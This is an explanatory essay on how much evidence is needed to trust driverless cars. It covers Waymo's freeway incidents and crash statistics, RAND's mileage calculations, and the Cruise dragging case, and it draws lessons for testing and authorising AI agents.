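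Waymo has often used less autonomy than its permit allowed. Its approved conditions already included freeways in March 2025, but it did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until that November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic. Six days later the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

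Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, according to Waymo. In response to the near miss, the DMV withdrew permission for driverless operation only on freeways, where the problem had occurred. Waymo can still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel, which returns it to the first step for those roads.

The earlier return to freeways is less reassuring. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May led to a restriction and a set of fixes, and that Waymo gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. The same kind of fault recurred just over three months later. Before freeway rides resume again, the DMV could ask for results on construction closures specifically, since a car can drive many freeway miles without meeting one. Even 300 closures handled correctly would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%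 per closure, and a rate close to 1% would be far too high for a large fleet.

### Why road miles are slow evidence

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher takes about 3 divided by that rate, in miles without a death:

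3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate similar to the human one to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than the human one.

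Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove safety before release. Fleets have since grown much larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million driverless miles in four cities by the end of 2025. The company added about 92 million in the same cities over the next six months. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 18 months. But it can drive that far only because it has already released the cars, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

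### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts below are approximations calculated from the differences Waymo published.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
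| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The most serious group had only three crashes, but the true reduction in that group is still probably at least 85%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

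The company built the human baseline from police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

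Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data and uses peer-reviewed methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

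The researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. This method probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is, since about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, including some that they should have reported.

The results differ most for San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. The human baseline matters a lot, because Waymo's injury-crash rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles in every city, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 2 in Phoenix to 6.7 in San Francisco.

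Streetsblog USA's main complaint is that human drivers set too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has good enough data on the miles driven by unimpaired people to compare its cars with them. A rough check is still possible using figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, which suggest that alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in up to about half of fatal crashes. If excluding such drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 29, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer.

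Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that driverless cars should be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. That is a judgement about what the public should accept, which more crash data can't settle. The existing evidence covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. It provides no support for Waymo's return to freeways.

It also covers only Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other operators because they don't publish their mileage. California's new rules require companies to report their mileage to the state.

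### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its deployment permit in September 2021, on the same day as Waymo (California DMV, 2021). Two years later, Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars in California.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

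Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and they didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff already knew about the dragging but relied on the video to show it instead of telling officials.

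On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

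Quinn Emanuel's account makes a deliberate cover-up at the DMV meeting less likely, but the effect was the same. A regulator that knew only about the first impact would have seen a crash that a human driver caused, and would have missed what the dragging revealed, a fault in software that every Cruise car was running.

Staged permission works only if whoever grants the next step learns about the failures in the last one. Here, the company that wanted to keep its permit also controlled most of the evidence. The same conflict can arise inside a business when the team that builds an agent also reports on its performance. Whoever authorises promotions should have direct access to the trace and the incident log, and omitting a known failure should by itself be grounds for demotion.

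### Lesser events and new software

Because deaths are rare, safety researchers rely on more frequent events, such as injury crashes and airbag deployments. This works if the same faults cause both these events and deaths. A car that follows too closely will probably have many mild rear-end collisions and a few severe ones, so a fall in mild collisions suggests that severe ones have become less likely too.

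Even then, injury crashes and serious crashes may not fall by the same percentage. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes had applied equally to serious ones, its cars would have had about ten serious crashes instead of three. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes was too pessimistic in this case, but it could be too optimistic for a system that avoids everyday minor crashes but fails badly in unusual situations.

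Crash counts leave out some dangers, such as a car entering a construction closure without hitting any workers. Cruise's car made its worst mistake after the collision, so a low collision rate would have been poor evidence that it would avoid that mistake. Similarly, the online shop's agent rarely getting a refund wrong is no evidence that it won't delete the customer database. The shop would learn more by counting how often its permission system refuses a destructive command, because each refusal is the same mistake caught before the command runs.

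Another problem, Reimer points out, is that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so many of its recorded miles may come from a system that no longer exists. Waymo combines the data from all its releases because each one has too little on its own, and says that recent miles make up most of the total. An early analysis of 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to today's 82%, but a steady long-run average can still include one bad release.

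Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four main cities in the first half of 2026. At its average crash rate, it would have about ten injury crashes a month, so a release that doubled the rate would probably be noticeable within a month or two. Serious crashes would happen only about once every six months. If a release made them five times as common, there would still be a 43% chance of having none in its first month.

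Waymo therefore tests each release before putting it on the road. It has also run its software through reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company can test an agent in the same way by replaying the agent's worst past incidents after every update, then giving the new version a small share of live work, as in a canary release. The company should also vary the details of each incident, because a fix that works for one construction closure may fail at another where the cones are placed differently.
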